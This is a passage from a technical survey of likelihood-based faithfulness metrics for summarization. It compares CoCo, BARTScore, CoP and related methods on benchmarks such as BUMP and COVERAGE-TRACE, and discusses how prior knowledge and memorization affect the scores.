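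Jia and colleagues also ran CoP with the BART model they used for BARTScore, which tests the effect of a second run more fairly. CoP compares the summary's probability given the article with its probability given the article and a copy of the summary. It scored 73.0 on QAGS-CNN/DM and 26.6 on QAGS-XSum, so the second run added 5.7 and 18.6 points over BARTScore without any masking. The gain is again larger on XSum, which suggests that comparing two runs matters more there than masking does.

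However, not every comparison helps. Jia and colleagues used LLaMA to test the parts of their own metric separately. The difference between the summary's log probabilities with and without the article scored 20.9 on QAGS-XSum but only 11.9 on QAGS-CNN/DM.

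## Tests that plant an error or change a source fact

Changing one thing and rescoring shows more clearly what affects a metric's score. A correlation with human ratings can't show which difference between two summaries changed the score. BUMP, a dataset by Ma and colleagues, has 889 matched pairs in which one summary differs from the other by a few words that make it unfaithful. COVERAGE-TRACE, a method from 2026, changes a fact in the source and leaves the summary as it is.

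### How BUMP plants its errors

To build BUMP, Ma and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for two tasks, each using the reference summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. In Task 1, workers were told which kind of error to add. A predicate error changes what happened, an entity error changes who or what was involved, and a circumstance error changes the time, duration or place. Each of these can be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes six kinds. The seventh is a coreference error, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing. Task 1 produced 693 pairs of original and edited summaries. In Task 2, other workers added any error they liked, which produced 196 more pairs. Only nine people passed the qualifying test for the first task and eight for the second, so BUMP reflects the habits of few writers.

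The edited text had to be fluent and the error plausible. For example, one reference says that thieves entered through a building's "communal elevator shaft". A worker in Task 1 replaced the elevator shaft with a staircase, and nine of the twelve metrics scored the original higher. A worker in Task 2 changed "communal" to "private". The article mentions that several businesses use the elevator, so "private" is wrong, but noticing this takes some common sense. Only four metrics, not including CoCo, scored the original higher than this edit.

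CoCo also failed when a worker replaced a woman's "old record player" with "a black and white TV". BARTScore, the plain-likelihood metric, failed on both pairs too, so its model gave the false versions a higher likelihood than the true ones.

### Good ordering without a usable cut-off

These are the results for CoCo and three other metrics, as percentages. QAFactEval, like Q², is a question-answering checker.

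| Metric | Ordering rate, Task 1 | Ordering rate, Task 2 | AUC, Task 1 | AUC, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9 | 93.4 | 60.1 | 57.4 |
| CoCo | 90.8 | 84.7 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 71.2 |
| Q² | 65.7 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 61.3 |

CoCo ranks second of the twelve metrics in Task 1 and third in Task 2 when they are compared by ordering rate. It ranks seventh in both tasks by AUC, with scores not far above guessing.

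Invented scores for five articles show how this affects someone who has to choose a cut-off:

| Article | Metric A, faithful | Metric A, edited | Metric B, faithful | Metric B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Metric A orders all five pairs correctly, but its AUC is only 60%. A cut-off of 0.33 accepts two edited summaries and rejects two faithful ones, and no other cut-off does better. Metric B orders the third pair incorrectly, but its AUC is 84%, and a cut-off of 0.5 misclassifies only one of the ten summaries. CoCo resembles metric A, and QAFactEval is closer to metric B.

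The two measures together give a rough idea of how small the effect of an error is. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the scores of faithful summaries across articles. Let $\delta$ be the average fall in score when someone plants an error, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of that fall. If everything follows bell curves and the size of the fall is unrelated to the starting score, then

$$\text{ordering rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\right), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right)$$

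where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The spread between articles, $\sigma$, lowers the AUC but has no effect on the ordering rate. CoCo's results in Task 1 imply that $\sigma$ is about 4.4 times $\delta$. The same calculation gives about 2.7 for BARTScore and 1.0 for QAFactEval.

Much of this happens because the score is an average over key tokens. In a summary with 25 key tokens, an error that reduces one token's drop from 0.40 to zero lowers the score by only 0.016. The score can easily vary by more than that between articles, depending on how closely each summary copies its source and how much of the source the mask hides.

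Ma and colleagues suggest calibrating such metrics to widen the gap between faithful and unfaithful summaries. Rescaling every score in the same way would not raise the AUC, because the scores would stay in the same order. To raise it, the correction would have to differ from article to article.

### Which errors CoCo orders correctly

The weak point of the causal argument is that a wrong word taken from the source can also have a large likelihood drop. The ordering rates for each kind of error in Task 1 can be used to test this.

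| Planted error | Pairs | CoCo | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic predicate | 116 | 88.8% | 96.6% |
| Extrinsic predicate | 76 | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Intrinsic entity | 128 | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Extrinsic entity | 115 | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Intrinsic circumstance | 82 | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| Extrinsic circumstance | 78 | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Coreference | 98 | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| *All intrinsic* | 326 | 88.7% | 92.3% |
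| *All extrinsic* | 269 | 92.6% | 93.3% |

CoCo does a little worse on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones, but the 3.9-point difference is within the margin of error of nearly five points. So CoCo rarely fails on intrinsic errors when the correct version is there for comparison. This fits the invented example of "Ingrid Dahl" and "Per Lunde", in which the wrong name had a large drop but the right name had a larger one.

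CoCo and BARTScore perform almost equally on extrinsic errors. BARTScore leads by 3.6 points on intrinsic errors and by 7.8 on intrinsic predicate errors, and both leads are statistically significant. We'd expect this if CoCo's subtraction gives undeserved credit to wrong words that appear in the source. Plain likelihood avoids that mistake because it doesn't involve masking the source. The two metrics also differ in other ways, such as BARTScore's use of logarithms, so the subtraction may not account for the whole difference.

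Circumstance errors are the hardest for both metrics to detect. CoCo's choice of key tokens is probably not the cause, even though it may leave out many changed numbers, because BARTScore counts every token and does hardly any better.

CoCo has the highest ordering rate of all twelve metrics on coreference errors, where it leads BARTScore by six pairs. One example of such an error, from the workers' training material, is referring to an ancient coin as "he". If CoCo counts only nouns and verbs, it skips the wrong pronoun, and the error can affect the score only by making later words less predictable.

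In Task 2, BARTScore improves slightly while CoCo loses six points. CoCo's worst result there is on intrinsic entity errors, where it orders 22 of 28 pairs correctly and BARTScore orders 27 correctly. Workers who were free to choose may have changed more adjectives and other modifiers, which CoCo might not count, but this is a guess because there are so few pairs.

### Planted errors are also unlikely wording

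BUMP has a confound that affects every metric built on likelihood. A planted error replaces the journalist's word with one that usually fits the sentence less well, which would tend to lower the likelihood even if the new word introduced no error. In Task 1, the edit lowered BARTScore in 637 of the 693 pairs and CoCo in 629. Likelihood alone is enough to explain nearly all of CoCo's success, since a word that is improbable with the full source can't lose much probability when the source is masked.

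Ma and colleagues found that the edited summaries mostly had a lower probability per token than the summaries BART wrote for the same articles. They take this as a sign that existing metrics may not work well on human-written errors. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the errors from that of human wording, because the unedited references would probably also have a lower probability than BART's summaries.

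This also makes BUMP a poor test of CoCo's subtraction, which is meant to catch errors that come from the language prior. Such errors are likely with or without the article, as with the first name "Kezia" in the summary about Scottish Labour. A person inventing a plausible mistake will seldom choose the word that BART would predict. Most of BUMP's errors are already unlikely with the full source, which leaves little for CoCo to subtract. BUMP is also limited to CNN/DailyMail, where Cao and colleagues found that the subtraction made hardly any difference even for machine-written summaries.

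To distinguish a metric's response to errors from its response to unlikely wording, a test also needs edits that change the words but not the facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) built such a test in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They used unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits, and had GPT-4 reword summaries in ways meant to preserve their content, such as paraphrasing or simplifying. A good metric should respond to the corrections and ignore the rewording, but some metrics' scores changed more after the rewording. Adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary also raised most metrics' scores, often by as much as a real correction did.

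None of those metrics uses plain likelihood. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested BARTScore, which does, along with MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a source supports a sentence. They had GPT-4o reword summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and they converted BARTScore from logarithms to a scale between 0 and 1.

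| Summary | BARTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| With synonyms | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| With an unrelated source sentence added | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Replacing words with synonyms cut BARTScore by more than half, while MiniCheck barely changed. Copying in an irrelevant sentence raised BARTScore above its original value. GPT-4o may have introduced some real errors, but an automatic check found contradictions in only 1.3% of the sentences with synonyms and 0.4% of the paraphrased ones. On summaries of stories and scientific papers, BARTScore started at only 0.03, so it had little room to fall.

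Neither study tested CoCo, but CoCo gives little weight to unusual synonyms, so it probably has the same weakness. Adding a harmless edit of the same size to each BUMP pair would show how much of CoCo's 90.8% depends on the error itself.

### COVERAGE-TRACE changes the source

Editing the source avoids part of this problem, because the words of the summary stay the same. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) uses this approach to find important facts that a summary leaves out. Suppose someone in a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats the figure, and another mentions only "a large share". If we change "three quarters" to "two thirds" in the transcript, the first summary should become less likely, while the second should be almost unaffected.

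Write $\tilde{x}$ for the source with one fact replaced. The response of a summary $y$ with $m$ tokens is the average fall in log probability:

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x})\Big]$$

A small response is evidence that the summary omits the fact. With several replacements for the same fact, the method averages the responses.

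Like CoCo, this method runs a model twice on a fixed summary and subtracts one result from the other. But it counts every token, uses logarithms, and changes a fact in the source instead of leaving gaps in the text. The user must also name the fact to change, whereas CoCo uses the summary to select what to hide.

Karkehabadi and colleagues made 80 matched pairs from 68 documents in QMSum, a collection of meetings with summaries that answer particular questions. One summary in each pair is the original reference, and the other leaves out or blurs a chosen fact. The facts include 24 reasons for decisions, 24 qualifications and 20 quantities. Fixed rules produced the omissions and one to three replacements for each fact. Four open-weight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters did the scoring. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the omission shows more evidence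 of omission than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Score | Falcon-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 58.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| One replacement | 77.9 | 75.6 | 71.3 | 76.4 |
| Several replacements | 82.5 | 80.2 | 76.4 | 81.4 |

Plain likelihood does about as well as BARTScore did on BUMP. Changing the fact adds 17 to 24 points, so the second run is clearly worth the extra computation here. With several replacements on Falcon, the score changes more for the summary that covers the fact in 72 of the 80 pairs (90%). CoCo orders a similar share of pairs correctly in Task 1 of BUMP (90.8%), but its AUC there is 56.4, compared with 82.5 here.

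The size of the edit probably explains part of this contrast, though the tasks and models also differ. When the two versions of a source differ by only a few words, the other factors that affect a summary's probability are nearly the same in both runs and cancel out. CoCo's sentence mask can hide a large part of an article, and a different part for each summary, so much of the variation between articles remains in the score.

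Averaging over several replacements helps less than the table suggests. The single replacement in the second row gave an AUC of 77.9 on Falcon, 4.6 points lower than using several. But when Karkehabadi and colleagues picked one of the available replacements at random, 20 times over, the AUC averaged 80.9 and never fell below 79.4. Most of the 4.6-point gap therefore seems to come from an unlucky choice of single replacement, and averaging itself adds about 1.6 points.

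The method works best on quantities. With one replacement on Falcon, its AUC is 88.8 for quantities, 76.6 for qualifications and 71.9 for the reasons behind decisions. Durations gave mixed results. In one pair, the reference summary had "two years" and the other had "several years", and changing the source to "four years" affected the vaguer summary slightly more.

### The fact and its wording

A summary's likelihood might fall after any disturbance to the source, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ran four controls, most of them with a single edit:

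| Control | AUC over the four models |
|---|---|
| Edits shuffled between examples | 53.3–55.3 |
| Unrelated text deleted | 49.3–52.7 |
| The chosen fact deleted | 73.1–78.7 |
| Effect of paraphrasing subtracted | 59.1–62.4 |

The first two controls remove almost all of the signal, so the response depends on altering the right passage. Deleting the fact works about as well as replacing it with a false one. This supports CoCo's approach, since it suggests that masking evidence is an adequate substitute for contradicting it, provided the mask covers the right passage.

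For the last control, they reworded the fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the response to the rewording from the response to the changed fact. If a summary loses 0.08 per token when the fact changes and 0.06 when only the wording does, the adjusted response is 0.02. Only 76 pairs had a usable paraphrase. The adjusted AUCs are only modestly above guessing, and with so few pairs the margin of error is probably seven or eight points. Much of the raw response therefore seems to reflect the loss of particular words. But subtracting a second noisy measurement would lower the AUC somewhat by itself, so the comparison may overstate the effect of wording.

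One fact about a decision depends on the word "simple". Changing it to "complex" in the source lowered the log-likelihood of the summary that covers the fact by 0.046 more per token than that of the summary that omits it. Over a 50-token summary, this difference would amount to 2.3, or a factor of ten in probability. Karkehabadi and colleagues then tried "straightforward", which preserves the meaning, and report a gap of −0.006. They present the change of sign as a failure, but that depends on what the second figure measures, which the paper leaves unclear:

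- If it is the response to "straightforward" alone, it is close to zero, as it should be when the fact hasn't changed. The example would then count in the method's favour.
- If it is what remains after subtracting the effect of "straightforward", the harmless rewording must have caused a gap of 0.052, more than reversing the meaning did.

Only the second reading fits their conclusion.

The primary schools example gives clearer evidence. The speaker says "7 in 10—nearly three quarters", and the edits replace only "three quarters". The edited source still contains "7 in 10", which supports the summary's figure well, yet the summary that repeats "three quarters" loses 0.081 more per token than the vaguer one. Some of that loss may come from the contradiction the edit creates, but the removal of the exact phrase is the more likely cause.

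BUMP and COVERAGE-TRACE thus find the same pattern, one by changing facts in the summary and the other by changing them in the source. Changing a fact usually moves the likelihood in the right direction, and the effect is specific to that fact, but it also depends on whether the summary and the source use the same words. Under CoCo, a summary that copies the source is therefore likely to have an advantage over one that paraphrases it, even when both are faithful.

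### Omissions and fabrications

The evidence from COVERAGE-TRACE is also limited. An automatic check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, such as replacements inside a longer word or edits that missed a second statement of the fact. Without those pairs, the AUCs for several replacements are 74.9 to 82.1, almost the same as before. Another 16 pairs still need human review.

Finding an omission is a different task from finding a fabrication. To test for an omission, we start with a fact in the source and check whether the summary depends on it. If a lorry in the summary is invented, the source has no matching fact to replace. With CoCo, we have to infer the fabrication from the summary's lack of response when the source is changed, but that lack of response can have other causes.

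Research on machine translation suggests that this difference matters in practice. In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) delete phrases from a source sentence and rescore its translation. In one example, a German translation leaves out "after landing", and it becomes more likely when those words are deleted from the English source, which reveals the omission. To find additions, they have to reverse the method, deleting phrases from the translation and scoring the source with a model that translates in the opposite direction.

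They tested both versions against errors that professional systems had really made and people had marked:

| | Omissions: precision | Omissions: recall | Additions: precision | Additions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22.3% | 18.8% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| Chinese to English | 25.8% | 62.0% | 1.7% | 40.6% |

Precision is the share of the method's warnings that were right, and recall is the share of the marked errors that it found. Additions were rare in these translations, which lowers any detector's precision. But about three in four omission warnings were false, even though the method is better suited to detecting omissions. COVERAGE-TRACE has had an easier test so far, because half of its summaries contain an omission and the method is given the fact to check.

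## Statements a model can guess without the source

A small likelihood drop can come from a word the source doesn't support, or from a supported word that the model would have predicted without the source. Before CoCo, researchers were already studying what a model predicts without the source.

### A rule based on the sign of the drop

In 2020, Filippova used such predictions to find unsupported words in WikiBio, a collection of short biographies paired with tables of facts. About 62% of the biographies contain something not in their tables. Filippova's rule compares the predictions of a model trained with the tables with those of a model trained without them.

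The score for a biography is the share of its tokens that the rule flags:

$$\text{hal}(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat{y}_t\neq y_t \ \text{ and } \ p_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})>p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the table, $m$ is the number of tokens, $p_0$ comes from the model without the table, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the token that the model with the table ranks first. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when both conditions in the brackets hold and 0 otherwise.

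The rule flags a word only when its drop is negative, meaning that the table makes the word less likely. Unlike CoCo, it therefore doesn't penalize a supported word for being easy to guess, but it misses any fabrication that the table makes even slightly more likely.

Filippova tested the rule by using it in training and did not check the flagged words against human labels. She sorted the training examples by score into five groups of equal size, then trained a model to write biographies with the group as part of its input. Given the cleanest group as input, the model produced sentences that people judged faithful 66% of the time, compared with 51% for the same model trained without groups. Both versions covered an average of 4.5 facts from the table. Grouping the examples by simple word overlap with the table raised the faithful share to 76%, though coverage fell slightly to 4.3.

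### Prior and posterior probabilities of a name

Instead of comparing the two probabilities, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, kept both. They studied named entities, which include people, places, dates and numbers. An entity's prior is its probability given only the rest of the summary, and its posterior is its probability given the source as well:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e)=\prod_{i} p_{\text{LM}}(e_i\mid e_{<i},c) \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e)=\prod_{i} p_{\text{cond}}(e_i\mid e_{<i},c,x)$$

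Here $e_i$ is the entity's token at position $i$, $c$ is the rest of the summary and $x$ is the source. The prior comes from the original BART. The posterior comes from another copy of BART, trained on articles and their reference summaries. Each summary had one random entity masked, and the model had to reproduce the complete text.

Multiplying the token probabilities treats the entity as a unit, which avoids CoCo's problem with the wrong name "Per Lunde". The models also use the words after the entity. After "A bridge near", a left-to-right model has to predict both what the writer will mention next and how to word it, while a model given the rest of the sentence mostly has to predict the wording. Cao, Dong and Cheung found that using the later words gave most true entities a higher posterior than an ordinary left-to-right summarizer did.

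Five annotators then labelled the entities in 800 summaries that BART had written for XSum articles:

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false, or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic error | 55 | 1.9% |

The paper calls unsupported but true entities "factual hallucinations". One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but the summary introduces him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Another reports a chameleon abandoned in Marl Park, and the summary correctly adds that the park is in Cardiff. By contrast, a summary about the siege of a Sydney cafe gives the cafe a made-up name, "Waverley".

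Just over half of the extrinsic entities were true, but Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of the unsupported content was wrong even in the best system they studied. Part of the difference probably comes from the unit of judgment, since a false sentence can contain a true name, and part may come from BART being a stronger model.

### What the classifier learned

The classifier labels a new entity by majority vote among the 20 labelled entities with the most similar features. The features are the prior, the posterior, and whether the entity appears in the article. One version predicts whether the article supports the entity, and another predicts whether the entity is true. These are the results on the 30% of the data held out for testing. F1 here weights the rarer and more common classes equally.

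| Method | Supported? Accuracy | Supported? F1 | True? Accuracy | True? F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears in the article | 92.93% | 91.73 | 81.25% | 74.19 |
| Filippova's rule, adapted | 74.18% | 54.99 | 84.54% | 57.80 |
| Classifier with all three features | 93.09% | 91.91 | 90.95% | 81.82 |

The adapted rule flags an entity if it is missing from the article and its prior exceeds its posterior. The rule does poorly on both questions. About 85% of the labelled entities are true, so answering "true" every time would match the rule's performance on truth. False entities typically have both a low prior and a low posterior, and the prior need not be higher.

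For judging faithfulness, the probabilities add almost nothing to a search for the name in the article. The gain is 0.16 points, or about one entity in a test set of roughly 840. Cao, Dong and Cheung discarded the 55 intrinsic errors, which favors word matching because such errors reuse names from the article. But there were so few that including them would lower its score by only about two points. The exclusion does more to limit what we can learn about CoCo from the study, because it removes the swapped names that can have a large likelihood drop.

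For truth, the probabilities matter much more, as removing one feature at a time shows:

| Feature removed | Supported? F1 | True? F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.82 |
| Appears in the article | 74.83 | 77.18 |
| Prior | 91.32 | 80.12 |
| Posterior | 91.12 | 70.30 |

The posterior probability averages 0.763 for supported entities, 0.599 for unsupported but true ones, and 0.133 for unsupported and false ones. It therefore separates true entities from false ones far better than supported from unsupported. This suits a factuality checker, but a faithfulness metric has to distinguish the first two groups, whose averages are close.

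Even for factuality, the classifier misses many false entities. When it sorts entities into the three groups, it correctly identifies 92% of the supported ones and 85% of the unsupported but true ones, but only 56% of the false ones. A whole summary's score is the classifier's lowest confidence that any of its entities is true. On QAGS-XSum, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.268 with human ratings, compared with 0.241 for CoCo, but with 239 summaries, the difference could easily be due to chance. On FRANK's XSum summaries, its partial correlation was 0.183, only slightly higher than ROUGE-L's 0.156.

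### What the subtraction discards

An entity's drop is its posterior minus its prior, so different pairs of values can give the same drop. If the drop is $d$, the prior can be anything from 0 to $1-d$. A drop of 0.90 means the prior is at most 0.10 and the posterior at least 0.90, but with a drop of 0.05 the prior could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

Suppose one summary of the Bergen item begins "A bridge near Bergen, Norway," and another mentions "an inspector from Stavanger". The item doesn't name the country or the inspector's home town, and she is really from Oslo. With invented probabilities, the two additions might look like this:

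| Entity | Status | Prior | Posterior | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Unsupported, true | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stavanger | Unsupported, false | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The drop does not distinguish "Norway" from "Stavanger", but the two probabilities show that the model gave "Norway" a high probability even without the item and "Stavanger" a low one even with it. The low drop for "American" in the Tiger Woods summary is ambiguous in the same way.

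Suppose the newspaper had instead written "near Bergen in western Norway". The item would then support the summary's "Norway", but the word's posterior was already 0.95 and can rise by at most 0.05. If it rises to 0.97, the drop is 0.07, and we can't tell from the drop or the pair of probabilities that the word is now supported. We can tell by checking whether "Norway" appears in the item, which is why the overlap feature matters so much for faithfulness.

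The case for keeping both probabilities is stronger in principle than in the data. Removing the prior lowered F1 by only 0.6 points for support and 1.7 for truth, so the posterior alone was nearly as useful as the two together. Cao, Dong and Cheung also didn't test a classifier that used only the difference between them, which would have directly measured how much information is lost by subtracting.

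### Where the guesses come from

Much of the knowledge behind the true additions came from XSum. Cao, Dong and Cheung trained a second posterior model on CNN/DailyMail and compared it with the one trained on XSum. The two models gave supported entities similar posteriors. However, many true but unsupported entities had a high posterior from the XSum model and a very low one from the CNN/DailyMail model. For the entities with the largest gaps, the researchers retrieved the ten most similar articles from each training set. Each entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the XSum articles and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail articles.

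It matters which model supplies the prior. In their setup, the prior comes from BART before it has trained on any BBC summaries, so a fact learned from those summaries raises the posterior as if the source had supplied it. Using the same summarizer for both runs, as CoCo does, is better for measuring faithfulness because a learned fact can then raise both probabilities and cancel out.

The cancellation can fail when a model's recall of a fact depends on a cue in the source. A model that has learned that Marl Park is in Cardiff can supply "Cardiff" only if it reads the park's name. If a mask hides the sentence with that name, the probability of "Cardiff" should fall, and the metric would count the drop as support from the article for a fact the article doesn't contain.

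When Xu and Durrett sorted the tokens of BART's XSum summaries, they used both kinds of prior: the original BART and the summarizer without an article. They measured the distance between two predictions by adding up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary:

$$D=\sum_{w}|p(w)-q(w)|$$

It is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with nothing in common. Here a model "agrees" if its distance from the full summarizer is at most 0.5:

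| How the summarizer reached the token | Original BART, no article | Summarizer, no article | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general language patterns | Agrees | Agrees | 17.6% |
| From summaries seen in fine-tuning | Disagrees | Agrees | 2.1% |
| From text seen in pre-training | Agrees | Disagrees | 2.5% |
| From the article | Disagrees | Disagrees | 69.6% |

The remaining 8% or so fall between these groups. Typical general patterns are "Nations" after "United" and "Obama" after "Barack". Models learn stock phrases from fine-tuning, such as the BBC's "letters from African journalists", which opens a series that makes up 0.5% of XSum's summaries.

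The map also limits how large CoCo's likelihood drop can be. If one token's probability falls by $d$ when the article is withheld, the other tokens must gain $d$ in total, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The distance is therefore at least $2d$, so a distance of 0.5 or less means a drop of at most 0.25. With an empty source, this applies to every token in the first two rows of the table. At least a fifth of the tokens in these summaries could not have a large drop even if the article fully supported them. Many of these tokens, however, are function words that CoCo doesn't count.

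The third row shows how much the choice of prior can matter. One CNN/DailyMail summary reads "Mason was drafted into the England squad following the withdrawal of Adam Lallana", which is almost word for word from the article. The summarizer with the article gave the first piece of "Lallana" a probability of 0.99. The original BART gave it 0.96 without the article, so the drop is 0.03 with that model as the prior. The summarizer without the article gave its highest probability, 0.34, to a different continuation, so the drop with it as the prior is at least 0.65.

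Even a single summarizer's prior is somewhat uncertain. Xu and Durrett trained another BART model to write reference summaries with no article, and compared it with the ordinary summarizer run without an article. The two models ranked the same token first in 55% of cases. Xu and Durrett considered this fairly high agreement, but in the other 45% the top prediction depends on how one obtains the prior.

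*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to recognize supported words that are predictable from earlier words. If an answer has already stated a fact from its source, removing the source will have little effect on a language model's internal states at later words that build on the fact. The method compares these states with and without the source, then subtracts from each token's change the changes of the preceding tokens, weighted by the attention the model gives them. A classifier trained on labelled tokens uses both the original change and the remainder. The method beat five others on two benchmarks, but none of the five compared runs with and without the source, so the result doesn't show how it would do against CoCo.

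### When the scoring model has read the article

A large language model may have read the article, or other reports of the same event, in training. Suppose a model has memorized that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620, and someone uses it to score summaries of two articles, one with the correct year and one that wrongly says 2013. These probabilities are invented:

| Year in the article | Year in the summary | Supported? | With the article | Without it | Drop |
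|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1620 | 1620 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2013 | 2013 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 2013 | 1620 | No | 0.08 | 0.90 | −0.82 |

The drop is correctly higher for "2013" than for "1620" as a summary of the wrong article. But a faithful summary of the wrong article scores ten times as high as a faithful summary of the correct one. A cut-off that works for unfamiliar events would reject true, supported statements about familiar ones.

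Statements could be easier to guess from a masked source than from an empty one. The text that a sentence mask leaves visible may be enough for the model to recall an article it has memorized, including the sentences that the mask hides.

Recent studies have measured how much models rely on memory rather than a supplied text, but none of those discussed here compares CoCo-type scores when the scoring model has and has not memorized the source. Most test sources that contradict the model's memory, whereas the source and the memory agree when a summary faithfully describes a familiar event.

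The 1620 example comes from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), in which nine open-weight models turned short lists of facts into sentences. Given 2013 as the date of the battle, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620. Such cases were rare. With Kimi K3 as judge, outputs based on false facts scored only 0.049 lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, than outputs based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human annotators, the difference was 0.177. Models thus mostly follow a source they can see, which is reassuring about the first of CoCo's two runs. In the second run, the evidence is hidden, and a model that remembers the fact would show a smaller drop.

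In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) provide some evidence about that second run. They tested 31 models on six kinds of fact, such as capitals and book authors. Without any supporting text, the smallest Pythia model completed 13% of the facts correctly and the largest 53%. For the base versions of Qwen3, the share rose from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion. A statement of such a fact would probably show a smaller drop under the larger model, even if the summary's source supports it.

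When the prompt contradicted the memorized fact, for example by stating that the capital of Poland is London, larger models also tended to rely more on memory. But changing only the wording of the question could shift how often a model relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) measures how far a contradicting text shifts a model's predictions for stable, changing and disputed facts. A drop measured with one prompt and one kind of fact may therefore be a poor guide to the drop with another prompt or kind of fact.

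This suggests scoring with a small model, as Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) did in *ConSens*. Their metric compares an answer's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely its words are, with and without a supporting document. They chose a one-billion-parameter version of Llama because smaller models are more likely to rely on the document than on their memory. In an answer about the scientist David Baker, that model gave the word "biochemist" a probability of about 0.0002 without a document and 0.004 with one. A model that remembered Baker's work would give the word a higher probability without the document, so adding the document would raise it less.

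When the experiments were repeated with larger models, the results were mixed. One test checked whether the score falls when the right abstract is missing from a set of three. Its AUC declined from 88% with the one-billion-parameter model to 82% with the 70-billion-parameter model, as we'd expect if the larger model had memorized more of the abstracts. But when another test on the same questions removed two crucial sentences from a single abstract, the AUC only fell from 93% to 92%. If memorization were the main cause, it should have noticeably lowered the AUC in both tests.

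*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) comes closest to testing a CoCo-type score under these conditions. The score is a sentence's average log probability with the source minus its average log probability without it. Its AUC was 74.5% on RAGTruth, which includes summaries and other text written from documents, and 70.0% on summaries of meetings. On RAGBench, a collection of short answers to questions, it was only 60.3%. Bouke argues that the AUC is lower there because a model can often answer such questions from memory, so removing the source changes the probability of a supported answer very little.

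The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, though. RAGBench also has the longest sources, and a length limit cut some text from nearly a quarter of its cases. MiniCheck judges support from a single reading, without comparing it to an empty source, yet its score fell even further between the same two benchmarks, from 83.1% to 64.7%. Something other than memory must make RAGBench hard, and it could also account for most of the decline in Bouke's score.

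A cleaner test needs events that the scoring model can't have memorized, and choosing recent articles isn't enough. *NeoQA* (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without documents. The model did better on older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, although its reported training cut-off was December of that year. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that articles published after a model's cut-off can still contain claims about older events and policies that the model has already learned. One could instead run CoCo on summaries of invented news events, like those in *NeoQA*, then train the scoring model on the articles and run it again. Any fall in the faithful summaries' scores would measure how much memorization reduces the drop in probability that CoCo relies on.

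## The method with large language models and beside current checkers

CoCo's scoring model is a fine-tuned summarizer, usually BART. CoP (She et al., 2022) uses the same kind of model but does not mask the article. FFLM (Jia et al., 2023) replaces the summarizer with LLaMA, which has no special training in summarization. Like CoCo, both metrics compare runs of a model on a fixed summary.

### Adding the summary instead of hiding the source

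CoP's second run uses the whole article plus a copy of the summary. The copy shows the model which words are coming, so most of them become more likely. A word that the article supports should gain little, because the article had already made it likely, and an unsupported word should gain a lot. For each token, the gain is

$$g_t = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, y) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where the extra $y$ in the first term is the copy. A large gain counts against a word, whereas in CoCo a small drop does.

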